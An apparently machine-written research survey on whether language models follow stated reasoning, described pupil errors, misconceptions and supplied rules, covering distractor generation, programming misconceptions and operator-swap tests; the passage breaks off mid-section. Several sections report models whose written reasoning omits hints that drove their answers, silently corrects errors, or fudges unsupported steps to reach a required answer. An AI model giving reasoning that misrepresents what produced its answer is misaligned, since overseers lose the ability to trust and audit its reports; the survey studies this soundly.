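# Do language models follow the reasoning and error descriptions they are given?

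## What counts as following a stated step, and how it is measured

A language model's final answer often comes after a passage that already determines what the answer should be, such as a description of a mistake to imitate, a correction from a user, a rule, an algorithm or the model's own reasoning. Sometimes the answer doesn't match the passage. Researchers have measured how often this happens in settings as different as school arithmetic and poker.

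Suppose a teacher tells a model that a pupil, Maya, takes the smaller digit away from the larger one in every column, then asks what Maya will write for 52 − 17. In the ones column Maya takes 2 from 7 and gets 5, and in the tens column she takes 1 from 5 and gets 4, so she will write 45. The model replies 35, which is the correct result of the subtraction but contradicts the teacher's description of Maya's method.

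### How a model arrives at an answer

A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far. The software picks one, appends it and repeats. The sentence about Maya and the expression "52 − 17", which usually appears with 35, both affect the answer only through these probabilities. Nothing in the procedure guarantees that the sentence affects the answer more than the expression does.

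A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer, and a reasoning model is one that developers have trained to write a long chain before answering. Much of that training is reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which rewards a model when its final answer matches a known correct one. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, described a simple version. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. A rule-based program gave each attempt a reward for a correct final answer, which it read from a fixed place such as a box, and an equally weighted reward for putting the reasoning between the right markers. Each attempt's reward *r* then became an advantage relative to its group:

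$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

These rewards don't depend on what the reasoning contains. An attempt whose reasoning reaches 12 but whose boxed answer is the correct 13 gets the same reward as one with sound reasoning throughout. The rewards do put some indirect pressure on the model to make its answer match its reasoning, because it will seldom get a hard problem right without using its reasoning. That pressure is probably weak on easy problems.

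### Definitions and rates

The implied answer is the result of carrying out the stated step as written, whether or not it correctly answers the question. In Maya's case, it is 45. A contradiction is a final output that is incompatible with the step. A reversion is a contradiction in which the step implies a wrong answer and the model gives the ordinary correct one, which is 35 in Maya's case. A reply of 44 would be a contradiction but not a reversion.

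Let *S* be the set of items whose step implies exactly one answer. For item *i*, write *a* for the implied answer, *c* for the correct answer and *y* for the output. Then:

$$\text{follow rate} = \frac{|\{i \in S : y_i = a_i\}|}{|S|}$$

$$\text{contradiction rate} = \frac{|\{i \in S : y_i \text{ is readable and } y_i \neq a_i\}|}{|S|}$$

$$\text{reversion rate} = \frac{|\{i \in S : a_i \neq c_i \text{ and } y_i = c_i\}|}{|\{i \in S : a_i \neq c_i\}|}$$

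Here is an invented set of 100 items like Maya's. Every description that implies one answer implies a wrong one.

| Stated step | Output | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Implies one answer | The implied answer | 56 |
| Implies one answer | The ordinary correct answer | 18 |
| Implies one answer | Some other number | 6 |
| Implies one answer | Cut off or unreadable | 5 |
| Too vague to imply one answer | Any | 15 |

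*S* has 85 items. The follow rate is 56/85 (66%), the contradiction rate is 24/85 (28%), and the reversion rate is 18/85 (21%). For the same outputs, the contradiction rate rises to 24/80 (30%) if a researcher drops the unreadable ones, to 29/85 (34%) if the researcher counts them as contradictions, and to 44/100 (44%) if the researcher counts the vague steps as contradictions too.

The way missing answers are scored can change a study's results. Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, measured how much written reasoning helps models decode puzzles, and scored the runs twice. When they counted truncated and missing answers as wrong, some models appeared to depend more on written reasoning, because those models often gave no answer without it. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, this scoring changed the apparent effect of reasoning from helpful to harmful, because the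 model often used up its token budget while reasoning.

The choice of denominator matters even when every output is readable. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) trained very small models on three-part chains such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96, where arithmetic is modulo 97, so −1 becomes 96. They defined two inconsistency ratios with the same numerator, the number of chains with a wrong middle step and a right solution. The first ratio divides this by the number of chains with a wrong middle step, and the second by the number with a right solution. If 900 of 1,000 chains end in the right solution, 50 have a wrong middle step, and 20 have both, the first ratio is 40% and the second is about 2%.

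### What differs from study to study

Either the experimenter writes the step, as with Maya, or the model does. The model's answer is more likely to agree with a step it wrote itself, since it may write one that leads to the answer it would have given anyway. A step supplied by the experimenter can be unlike anything the model would write.

If the stated step is right, it implies the correct answer, so a match doesn't show whether the model used the step or ignored it. Most of the informative items therefore have a wrong step.

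Checking whether a model followed a stated step requires deciding what the step implies. A short program can do this for column subtraction, but a person or another model has to interpret a paragraph of free reasoning, and two readers may disagree. Reading the model's output is a similar but smaller problem. Readers will rarely disagree about a single letter in a box, but they easily can about which number is the answer in a long reply that mentions two.

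Whether a high follow rate is good depends on the task. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe a model that works out a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 when it should be 13, then adds 13 to the other two sides without mentioning the change. If those sides are 5 and 12, the written step implies a perimeter of 33, but the model gives the correct answer, 30. This helps a user who wants the perimeter but not one who wants to audit the working, and Barez and colleagues class such silent corrections as unfaithful. In Maya's case the teacher asked for the mistake, so correcting it is a failure. Training a model hard to be correct could plausibly cause both this failure and the correct answer on the triangle.

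### Three ways of measuring

The most direct method is to work out beforehand which answer the stated step implies, then compare it with the model's output. Scoring needs no interpretation once the items are written, but the method works only for steps that imply one answer. Chance can also inflate the result. With four options, a model that ignores the step and guesses will match the implied answer a quarter of the time.

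Researchers can instead alter a step, for example by planting a mistake in a chain of thought, and check whether the answer changes. Wang and colleagues replaced the middle number in their chains with a random one and counted how often the model's most probable solution stayed the same. When the training data contained few errors, the solution nearly always changed with the altered step. Once errors in the middle steps of the training data passed a threshold, the solution rarely changed, and the models computed it directly from the original expression. These models had three layers and were trained only on arithmetic, so the result shows what can happen in training but not how often it happens in commercial systems. Another limitation is that the model did not write the altered text, and an unchanged answer may mean that it sensibly corrected an obvious error.

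Where the text is too free for either approach, researchers use a judge model to label whether the reasoning and the answer agree. Judges make mistakes, and when contradictions are rare, false detections can outnumber real ones. If a judge mislabels 20% of texts in both directions and the true contradiction rate is 5%, the measured rate will be 23%. This level of error is realistic. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) used a judge for a related labelling task in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, and it agreed with their own labels 80% of the time.

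The choice of judge can matter as much as its accuracy. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) labelled whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 10,276 cases where a hint had changed a model's answer. A list of 38 text patterns found acknowledgment in 74.4% of cases, the patterns backed by a panel of three judge models found it in 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 alone found it in 69.7%. The panel method and Claude differed by 43 points on hints phrased as someone's opinion, mostly because the panel method counted a bare mention as acknowledgment, while Claude looked for signs that the answer depended on the hint. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of twelve models by the panel method and seventh by Claude.

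### Agreement and faithfulness

Reasoning is faithful if it reflects what in fact produced the answer, and an answer can agree with the stated reasoning without meeting that condition. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A, and examining cases where the model had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Many of the other chains argued in detail for the hinted option and then chose it, so the answer agreed with reasoning that did not cause it. It is safer to infer unfaithfulness from disagreement than faithfulness from agreement, because an answer that contradicts the stated reasoning must depend partly on something else.

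Later work has found different percentages from Anthropic's. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the hint test on 12 open-weight reasoning models and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek R1's rate was 74.8%, almost double Anthropic's figure, but the prompts, model version and labelling all differed, so the gap is poor evidence that the model itself had changed.

Dhoot and Hao tested 11 recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each on 60 questions it could usually answer unaided. Every model chose a wrong option more often when a simple hint pointed to it than when there was no hint, even counting only the responses that didn't acknowledge the hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. The researchers also tried hints that had to be decoded, such as giving the answer as the letter at position (X + D) mod 4. With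 these hints, the difference was at most 5 points, and models that used the hint generally wrote out the decoding.

Zaman and Srivastava argue that a chain of thought that omits a hint is not necessarily unfaithful. A chain compresses a large parallel computation into a few sentences, so it may leave out the hint and still be accurate about what it includes. When they sampled 16 chains per question, gemma-3-4b-it, a small model, mentioned a professor's hint at least once in about 90% of cases. For hints hidden in metadata, extra samples made almost no difference. The objection is a good reason not to read 25% as the share of honest chains, but it is a weaker defense of any particular chain that omits the hint, because a reader usually sees only one chain.

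Agreement seems to reveal more about causes when the model needs the written working. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) covers 21,272 runs with clues too complex for the model to use without a chain of thought. The evaluators replaced multiple choice with free-response questions to rule out guessing, and used a rather unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues. They found only three runs in which the chain plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps of working it out. That standard is looser than Anthropic's. When METR required an explicit mention, the models fell short even on complex clues. In Maya's subtraction, by contrast, a current model can produce 35 without writing any working, so a description of her error may play no part in the answer, however clearly the model restates it.

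## School mathematics: turning a described error into the wrong answer it implies

A distractor is a wrong option in a multiple-choice question. The best distractors come from mistakes that pupils really make, because the teacher can then see from a pupil's choice what went wrong. Good distractors take teachers a long time to write, so researchers have tried using language models to write them. In one version of the task, the model gets a question and a description of an error, and has to produce the wrong answer that the error leads to.

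The correct answer to "Calculate 130% of 40" is 52. Parikh, Scarlatos and colleagues (2025), in *LOOKALIKE*, pair this question with the description "Finds 13% of an amount rather than the percentage being asked", which implies 5.2. A model they fine-tuned for the task answered 12. That is 30% of 40, which a pupil would get by dropping the 1 from 130 instead of the 0. The answer contradicts the description, but it isn't a reversion to the correct answer, 52.

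### Early signs of the problem

In *Math Multiple Choice Question Generation via Human-Large Language Model Collaboration* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2024), four current or former mathematics teachers wrote 20 questions with GPT-4. For each question, GPT-4 proposed three misconceptions, each with a distractor and a feedback message, and the teachers edited whatever they thought was wrong. They accepted the misconception, distractor and feedback in 37% of the 60 cases. In another 35%, they kept either the misconception or the distractor and rewrote the other, often because the two didn't match. For example, when a question asked for the simplified form of √8, GPT-4 described a pupil who believes that every square root is already in its simplest form. That pupil would answer √8, but GPT-4's distractor was √2.

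The 35% isn't a contradiction rate, because the teachers also rewrote parts they merely found unlikely, and some of the 20% of cases they rejected outright were mismatches too. One of the rejected mismatches was a reversion to a correct answer. The question asked for a fraction equal to 6/18, and GPT-4 described a pupil who doesn't divide the top and bottom by the same number, but the distractor was 3/9, which a pupil gets by dividing both by 2.

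Models at this time also had trouble guessing which errors pupils make. Feng, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Automated Distractor Generation for Math Multiple-choice Questions via Large Language Models*, found that models wrote mathematically valid distractors but were not fully aware of common errors among real students. Training can fix much of that without fixing the mismatches, as Fernandez, Scarlatos and colleagues (2024), in *DiVERT*, discovered. They wrote the probability of a distractor *d* for a question *s* as a sum over possible errors *e*:

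$$p(d \mid s) = \sum_{e} p(e \mid s)\, p(d \mid s, e)$$

One model with 7 billion parameters learned the first factor, how likely each error is. A second learned the other factor, how likely each distractor is given the error. A third inferred the error behind a given distractor, and its output helped to train the other two. Two mathematics teachers rated the system's error descriptions 3.07 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.23 for human-written descriptions and 2.56 for GPT-4o's.

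The second factor remained the weak point. By far the most frequent failure Fernandez and colleagues saw was a distractor that didn't match the error described. For 6/9 ÷ 3, the system described a pupil who divides only the denominator by 3, which gives 6/3, but it wrote 6/1 as the distractor. The researchers say all their baselines, including GPT-4, also failed this way, but they don't give a count.

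### Training a model on its own mismatches

Parikh and colleagues studied the second factor directly, using 1,434 questions for pupils aged 10 to 13. Each question had three distractors, each with a teacher's description of the error behind it. They measured exact match, the share of test items on which the model's answer equals the teacher's distractor, and averaged it over five splits of the data. No question appeared in both the training and test parts of a split.

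Ordinary fine-tuning shows the model a question, a description and the teacher's distractor, and makes that distractor more likely. It never shows the model an answer to avoid. Direct preference optimization does, by training on pairs of answers to the same input. If *x* is the question with its error description, *w* the preferred answer and *l* the dispreferred one, the loss for a pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(w \mid x)}{\pi_0(w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(l \mid x)}{\pi_0(l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

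Here π is the model during training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before training, σ is the logistic function, and β was 0.5. At the start, the bracketed term is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the answer 5.2 and halves that of 12, the loss falls to 0.41. The formula has no term for carrying out the error, so anything the model learns about consistency must come from the choice of pairs.

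The simpler way to build pairs is to prefer the teacher's distractor for the described error over the teacher's distractors for the question's other two errors. LookAlike instead has the fine-tuned model write several answers to each error description. Answers identical to the teacher's distractor are preferred and all others are dispreferred, so the 12 in the percentage example would be dispreferred. LookAlike repeats this after every pass through the data so that the pairs reflect the model's current mistakes.

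Preference training made the models worse after a few passes, so Parikh and colleagues alternated it with ordinary fine-tuning.

| Training method | Exact match without alternation | Exact match with alternation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 44.76% | – |
| DiVERT | 45.64% | – |
| Preference pairs from teachers' distractors | 47.68% | 51.44% |
| LookAlike | 47.98% | 51.56% |

About half of the gain over ordinary fine-tuning came from the alternation. Mining the model's own mismatches added 0.12 percentage points to the result from training on the teachers' pairs. Each test split held roughly 500 items, so a 0.12-point gain is less than one item per split.

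Parikh and colleagues argue that LookAlike is still the more scalable method because it doesn't rely on ground-truth labels. But it sorts the model's answers by comparing them with the teacher's distractor, so it needs the same labels as the simpler method. Its advantage is instead that it can produce any number of dispreferred answers. They limited it to three per item for a fair comparison, so the results don't show whether more would help.

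### What a miss means

The best of these models failed to produce the teacher's distractor 48% of the time. A miss doesn't necessarily contradict the error description, because many descriptions allow several answers. For example, if a pupil asked for the lowest common multiple of 12 and 15, which is 60, finds a common multiple but not the lowest one, the answer could be 120, 180 or 240. One of the baselines in the DiVERT study wrote this description and then gave 75, which contradicts it because 75 isn't a multiple of 12. If the teacher's distractor had been 180, exact match would have marked both 120 and 75 as misses, even though 120 fits the description.

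LookAlike pairs the same error description with two different wrong answers. The question says that 3/7 of a group are boys and asks for a possible ratio of boys to girls. The correct answer is 3:4. The error description is "Uses the denominator when converting from fractions to ratio, rather than numerator." The dataset lists 3:10 as the resulting answer, while the instructions for human raters list 3:7. If anything, 3:7 is the more natural reading, but a model that gave it would not have matched the dataset's answer.

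Teachers' error descriptions also don't always match their own distractors. Parikh and colleagues asked two people with teaching experience to rate 40 pairs of descriptions and distractors as consistent, partly consistent or inconsistent. The average was 0.812, apparently on a scale where 1 means full consistency, and the two raters agreed only moderately. If a description doesn't lead to the teacher's distractor, a model that follows it faithfully will usually be marked wrong. Exact-match scoring may also reject an equivalent answer written in a different form, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2.

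For these reasons, exact match overstates how often answers contradict the descriptions. LookAlike also trains the model to avoid every non-matching answer, including those that follow from another reading of the description. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model learning how these particular teachers turn descriptions into numbers.

A match is also imperfect evidence because a model can learn which wrong answers are common without using the description. Fernandez and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on the same questions without error descriptions, and with three guesses per question it produced 42% of the teachers' distractors. LookAlike's scoring also requires each guess to go with the right description, so ordinary fine-tuning's 45% requires some use of the descriptions, but probably less than the figure suggests.

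### Checking the misses by hand

Zengaffinen, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Model Incorrect Student Reasoning?*, measured how much of the gap is due to ambiguous error descriptions. They gave DeepSeek-V3.2, a reasoning model, 429 questions from the learning platform Eedi, each with one error description, and asked for the answer of a pupil who makes that error. The model's answer matched a teacher's distractor for the same error in 62% of cases. The researchers then read the reasoning behind each of the other answers to see whether the model had applied a reasonable interpretation of the description. Including the answers where it had, 92% of all answers were consistent with the description.

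About 30 of the 38 percentage points of misses were not contradictions, which leaves a contradiction rate of about 8%. I'd treat that rate as a low estimate.

The check accepted answers in which the model had added a second error, though this was rare. The researchers could also see the model's explanation when they judged each answer, which could make an odd reading of the description look reasonable. They report no second reader for this check.

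If the same four in five held for LookAlike, its contradiction rate would be about 10%. The true rate is probably higher, because its 7-billion-parameter model wrote the distractor without any working. Working seems to help a model avoid the correct answer. Zengaffinen and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3.2 for three distractors per question without describing any error. It listed the correct answer as a distractor an average of 0.39 times per question when it had to answer directly, and 0.02 times with reasoning.

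### Choosing among fixed options

Limiting the possible answers also reduces the ambiguity. Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make Mistakes*, showed models a question with four options and a description of a pupil's misconception, and asked which option the pupil would choose. GPT-4.1 picked the wrong answer that matched the misconception 66.3% of the time, although it could solve 92.4% of the questions. GPT-4o did so 64.1% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, 40.8%. The prompt told the models not to give the correct answer, so a model that ruled it out but ignored the misconception would pick the matching option a third of the time by guessing. Llama's score is therefore only weak evidence that it was using the descriptions.

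Even with four options, a described error can fit more than one wrong answer. One question was which of 2, 12, 18 and 20 is a common multiple of 4, 6 and 12, and the described error was finding a multiple of one number but not of the whole group. The expected answer was 20, but 18 fits equally well because it is a multiple of 6. Ross and Andreas's trained version of Llama chose 12, the correct answer, which is a reversion whether the error implies 18 or 20.

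They had trained it with a method called MISTAKE, which needs no human examples of errors. A model first proposes wrong answers to a question. For each one, a second model infers a misconception that would explain it, and a third works out what a pupil with that misconception would answer. The example passes a consistency check if that answer matches the original wrong answer.

Suppose the question asks for the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10, which is 27. For the wrong answer 17, the inferred misconception might be that the range is the largest number in the list. A simulated pupil with this misconception would answer 17, so the example passes. For the wrong answer 2, the inferred misconception might be that the pupil doesn't subtract the smallest number from the largest. This is too vague to imply 2, so the simulated pupil might instead answer 12 by subtracting the last number from the first.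 In the best version of the method, Ross and Andreas dropped examples in which the simulated pupil gave the correct answer, and counted examples that passed double in training. They trained the second and third models on the remaining examples, used those models to generate new ones, and repeated this for four rounds.

Accuracy at choosing the pupil's option rose from 40.83% to 44.43%. The check helped more with writing distractors. Of Llama's initial wrong answers, 22.56% matched one of the experts' distractors, compared with 37.14% of those that passed the check. The same filter raised GPT-4.1's match rate from 44.7% to 49.0%. These gains come largely from discarding answers, so they show that the check selects better distractors, not that the model has become much better at following a description. The same base model also performs every step, so an example will pass the check if the model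 misinterprets the error in the same way in both directions.

*MalruleLib* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) used a stricter method, writing 101 documented pupil errors as computer programs. Running a program gives the wrong answer, so nobody has to interpret a written description of the error. Nine models with 4 to 120 billion parameters were consistently worse at predicting these wrong answers than at solving the problems. They did substantially worse still when they had to carry an error over to a different type of problem, which is harder than applying a described error to a single question.

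### Correct reasoning bent to reach a wrong answer

Models tend to solve a problem before writing distractors for it. Zengaffinen and colleagues found that 92.5% of DeepSeek-V3.2's reasoning texts and 97.8% of those from GLM-4.7, another reasoning model, contained a full solution before any distractor. In roughly three quarters of these, the model then returned to a particular step and made an error there. This procedure is sensible and resembles what experts on test-writing recommend. Telling the models the correct answer slightly improved their distractors.

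A model can fail to find a plausible mistake when the wrong answer is fixed in advance. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 a word problem and a pupil's wrong answer, and asked for the working of a pupil who reaches that answer through one plausible mistake. In one problem, Julia buys a package of spoons, her husband adds 5, she uses 3, and 12 are left. Claude set up x − 3 + 5 = 12 and correctly found x = 10. The required answer was 4, so it added that since Julia had used 3 of her original spoons, the package size was 10 − 6 = 4, although the problem contains no 6.

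Ikram and colleagues call this "correct-then-fudge". In another case Claude reached the correct answer, 18, said it was wrong, and wrote 12 × 3 ÷ 2 = 36, although that calculation also gives 18. The required wrong answer does not follow from the stated reasoning, which is correct. In LookAlike, the model's answer may also fail to follow from what is stated, but what is stated there is an error.

A judge model gave the lowest realism score to 23.8% of 26,584 such texts. It was supposed to use that score for correct-then-fudge, incoherent arithmetic, and errors that no pupil of that age would make, so the share of correct-then-fudge alone is unknown. The judge also missed some cases. One text in the final dataset reaches the correct answer, that Caitlin can make 11 bracelets, then doubles it to the required 22 without giving a reason. The prompt may have contributed to the problem, because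 it included the correct answer and an instruction not to refer to it.

Ikram and colleagues also tested whether models would carry on with an error that was already on the page. They took 587 flawed solutions from MathDial, a set of tutoring dialogues in which GPT-3.5 plays the pupil, and hid the ending of each. The prompt told the model to continue the work as its own, keep all the mistakes and give a final answer. These are some of the results without worked examples in the prompt:

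| Model | Pupil's wrong answer | Correct answer | Some other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.6% | 70.4% | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35.8% | 48.9% | 15.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 34.4% | 25.6% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 42.2% | 31.7% | 26.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57.6% | 27.8% | 14.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning effort | 49.9% | 17.9% | 32.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned for the task | 70.2% | 4.6% | 25.2% |

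Among the Claude models, the most capable one reverted most often. Ikram and colleagues conclude that more capable models aren't necessarily better at following a pupil's error. The largest Gemma model followed the errors best in its family, so the results don't show that greater capability makes models worse at this.

Some of Opus 4.6's correct answers may not be reversions, because if the pupil's mistake was in the hidden lines, the visible work was sound and implied the correct answer. This can explain only part of the result. With five worked examples in the prompt, gpt-oss-20b reached the pupil's answer on 61.7% of the items, so the visible work must usually have been enough to recover it. Opus 4.6 reached it on only 25.7%, so on at least 36% of the items it missed a wrong answer that a much smaller model found from the same text.

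## Programming: answering as someone with a stated misconception

Current models do much better when the prompt states the error and lists the possible answers than when they have to infer the error from a pupil's working. Yeltekin and Bauer (2026), in *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, gave 13 models descriptions of mistaken beliefs about Python and told them to answer as someone who holds those beliefs. The best model gave the answer those beliefs imply on 58 of 60 questions, and the worst did so on 23.

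The 30 misconceptions come from ProgMiscon, an online catalogue of errors that students make. For each misconception, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote a four-option multiple-choice question and a true/false question. The researchers reviewed all the questions and revised four. Every question has a correct answer and a wrong answer that follows from the misconception.

One of the misconceptions is that `and` always evaluates both of its sides. In the question about it, a program creates an empty list called `lst`, tests the condition `len(lst) > 0 and lst[0] == 1`, and prints "safe" if the condition is false. The left side is false because the list is empty. Python then skips the right side, because `and` can only be true if both sides are, as the University of Tartu's *Short-Circuit Evaluation* (2025) explains. So the program prints "safe". Someone with the misconception expects Python to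 evaluate the right side too, which would cause an IndexError because an empty list has no first item. The implied answer is the IndexError, and a model that answers "safe" has reverted.

| Model | Followed | 95% interval | Other wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.7% | 89–99% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.0% | 86–98% | 1.7% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 86.7% | 76–93% | 1.7% | 11.6% |
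| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 74–92% | 0.0% | 15.0% |
| OLMo-3 7B | 76.7% | 65–86% | 3.3% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 61.7% | 49–73% | 3.3% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-coder 14B | 55.0% | 42–67% | 8.3% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-coder 7B | 53.4% | 41–65% | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-coder 30B | 45.0% | 33–58% | 1.7% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.3% | 27–51% | 6.7% | 55.0% |

The intervals, which are not from the study, use Wilson's method and treat the 60 questions as a random sample of similar ones. They are probably a little too narrow, because there are two questions about each misconception and a model that misreads the description may get both wrong. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol differ by only one question, which is too few to show which is better. The gap between either of them and the weakest Qwen models is far too large to be due to chance.

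Since every misconception implies a wrong answer, the last column is the reversion rate. Across all 13 models, 176 of the 205 contradictions were reversions. This is partly because a true/false question has only one wrong answer, so any contradiction on it must be a reversion.

### How easy the task was

The true/false questions also make it easier to match the description, because each has only one wrong answer. A model that ignored the description and picked wrong answers at random would match it on every true/false question and about a third of the others. Its follow rate would be about 67%, higher than that of five of the models. But it would also choose a different wrong option on about a third of all questions, and no real model did so on more than 13%. So when models avoided the correct answer, they usually weren't guessing among the wrong ones.

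The answer options may still have helped the models. In the `and` question, the implied answer reads "An IndexError from evaluating lst[0] on an empty list", which nearly restates the misconception. The other options are a TypeError, which nothing in the program suggests, and the message for a list whose first item is 1. A model could probably pick the IndexError as the most likely beginner's mistake without reading the description. Asking the same questions without the description, and requesting only a likely wrong answer, would show how much of the 97% depends on the stated misconception.

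Yeltekin and Bauer tested the misconceptions only with answer options listed. The exact-match rates in school mathematics suggest that producing an answer is harder than choosing one. The researchers also asked for free answers when the models were solving the questions normally, but only 27 of the 60 questions made sense without their options.

The questions may also favor Claude models, because one of them, Fable 5, wrote them. Other Claude models might interpret the descriptions as Fable 5 did and so find the intended answers more easily. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.0%, so this advantage is unlikely to be large, at least among the strongest models. It's less clear that beginners would give the intended answers, because no students took the test.

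### Does training on code cause reversion?

Qwen3-coder 30B solved 58 of the 60 questions when asked to answer normally, but it followed the misconception on only 27. When Yeltekin and Bauer showed it a question with the misconception's answer and asked which of the 30 misconceptions was responsible, it chose correctly 70% of the time, so a failure to understand the misconceptions doesn't fully explain the result.

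Their explanation is that the "coder" models have trained on so much correct code that a description in the prompt can't stop them from trying to answer correctly. They saw Qwen3-coder start reasoning from the misconception, then switch midway to solving the question. The study's three pairs of coder and general models of equal size allow a rough test of this explanation.

At 30 billion parameters, the coder model followed the misconception on 25 fewer questions than the general model and reverted on 25 more. At 14 billion, the coder model followed it on four fewer, which could easily be chance, and reverted on only one more. Most of that gap came from other wrong answers. At 7 billion, the coder model reverted less often than the general model, on 20 questions compared with 33.

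So the explanation depends on comparing the two 30B models, which may differ in more than their training on code. Qwen3-coder 30B has no thinking mode, according to the model card from Qwen, the Alibaba team that develops both models, so it doesn't write a separate chain of thought before its reply. The reasoning that Yeltekin and Bauer inspected must have been part of the reply. They ran the open models with Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, whose *Thinking* guide lists Qwen 3 among the models that think by default.

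That would mean the 30B comparison is between a reasoning model and a non-reasoning model, but this isn't certain. Qwen split the general 30B model into separate reasoning and non-reasoning versions in July 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*), and the study identifies the model only as "Qwen3:30b". Ollama lists the non-reasoning version separately as *qwen3:30b-instruct*, which suggests that the plain name refers to the reasoning version. But Ollama's *qwen3:4b* page shows a chart for the non-reasoning version directly under the plain 30B name.

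If the general model was reasoning, its longer working could explain some or all of the 42-point gap. Yeltekin and Bauer list reasoning ability among the factors that seem to matter most. The Qwen2.5 pairs are cleaner comparisons because none of those four models is a reasoning model. These pairs show no consistent harm from training on code.

### Reversion in general-purpose models

Other experiments with programs show that general models have the same difficulty. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the formal rules of a small C-like language and asked for the final values of a program's variables. In one version they swapped the meanings of familiar operators, so that + subtracts and − adds. In another they replaced the operators with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, whose meanings as operators are defined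 only in the supplied rules.

These accuracies are for short programs written by people, with the rules in one of the two notations the researchers used. The first two models wrote out their reasoning because the prompt told them to.

| Model | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 3% | 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78% | 2% | 38% |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 32B | 93% | 21% | 72% |
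| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 79% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 97% | 94% |

Llama applied a supplied rule to an unfamiliar symbol more than half of the time, but almost never to a plus sign. The rules were equally explicit in both cases, so the plus sign's familiar meaning must have interfered. Llama is a general model, so this interference doesn't require specialized training on code. The results don't show how often Llama reverted to the usual meanings, because a wrong final value may not be the one those meanings would produce.

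Asking for written reasoning raised Llama's accuracy from 29% to 75% with the usual meanings, but with swapped meanings accuracy stayed at 3–4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results show that the difficulty isn't inherent in language models, at least on short programs. On very long computer-generated programs, its accuracy was 69% with the usual meanings and 26% with swapped ones.

In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) used the same swaps in an easier task and included coder models. The models had to predict whether a program would run and, if not, which rule it broke. On the short human-written programs, with both models writing out their reasoning, Qwen2.5-coder 14B fell from 96% to 74% when the operators swapped meanings, and Ministral 3 14B, a general model, fell from 99% to 79%. The comparison is weak because the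 models come from different developers and generations, but it shows no special weakness in the coder model.

A drop of about 20 points is roughly what one would expect from a model that ignored the swap. Division by zero is one of six equally common cases in the dataset. After the swap, \* means division, so a model that still reads \* as multiplication would not recognize a division by zero. Getting all of those programs wrong would lower its accuracy by about 17 points. Marinov and colleagues did find that accuracy on division by zero fell.

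Ekaterina Kochmar, a computer scientist who works on educational uses of language models, told Education Week (2025) that models are strongly primed to answer any question correctly, which makes it hard to get a wrong answer from them and harder still to get one that fits a particular pattern. This broader explanation fits the evidence better than training on code does, but it doesn't explain why Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol reverted on only two questions each, since both have surely been trained heavily to answer correctly.

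### Keeping a misconception after feedback

The Python test requires one answer, but a simulated student for training teachers has to keep its misconception throughout a conversation, including when the teacher objects. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) tested seven models with 4 to 120 billion parameters on mathematics questions from MalruleLib and Eedi. The prompt cast the model as a student who believed a given wrong answer was correct, and included a remark from the teacher.

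The remark came in three kinds. Targeted feedback addressed the misconception behind the wrong answer. Misaligned feedback addressed a different misconception on a similar topic. Generic feedback was always the same message, that the answer was wrong and the student should try again. Do and colleagues hold that a faithful simulated student should switch to the correct answer after targeted feedback and not otherwise. If *F* is the share of cases in which the model switches to the correct answer after feedback of each kind, their Selective Flip Score is

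$$\text{SFS} = F_{\text{targeted}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(F_{\text{misaligned}} + F_{\text{generic}}\right)$$

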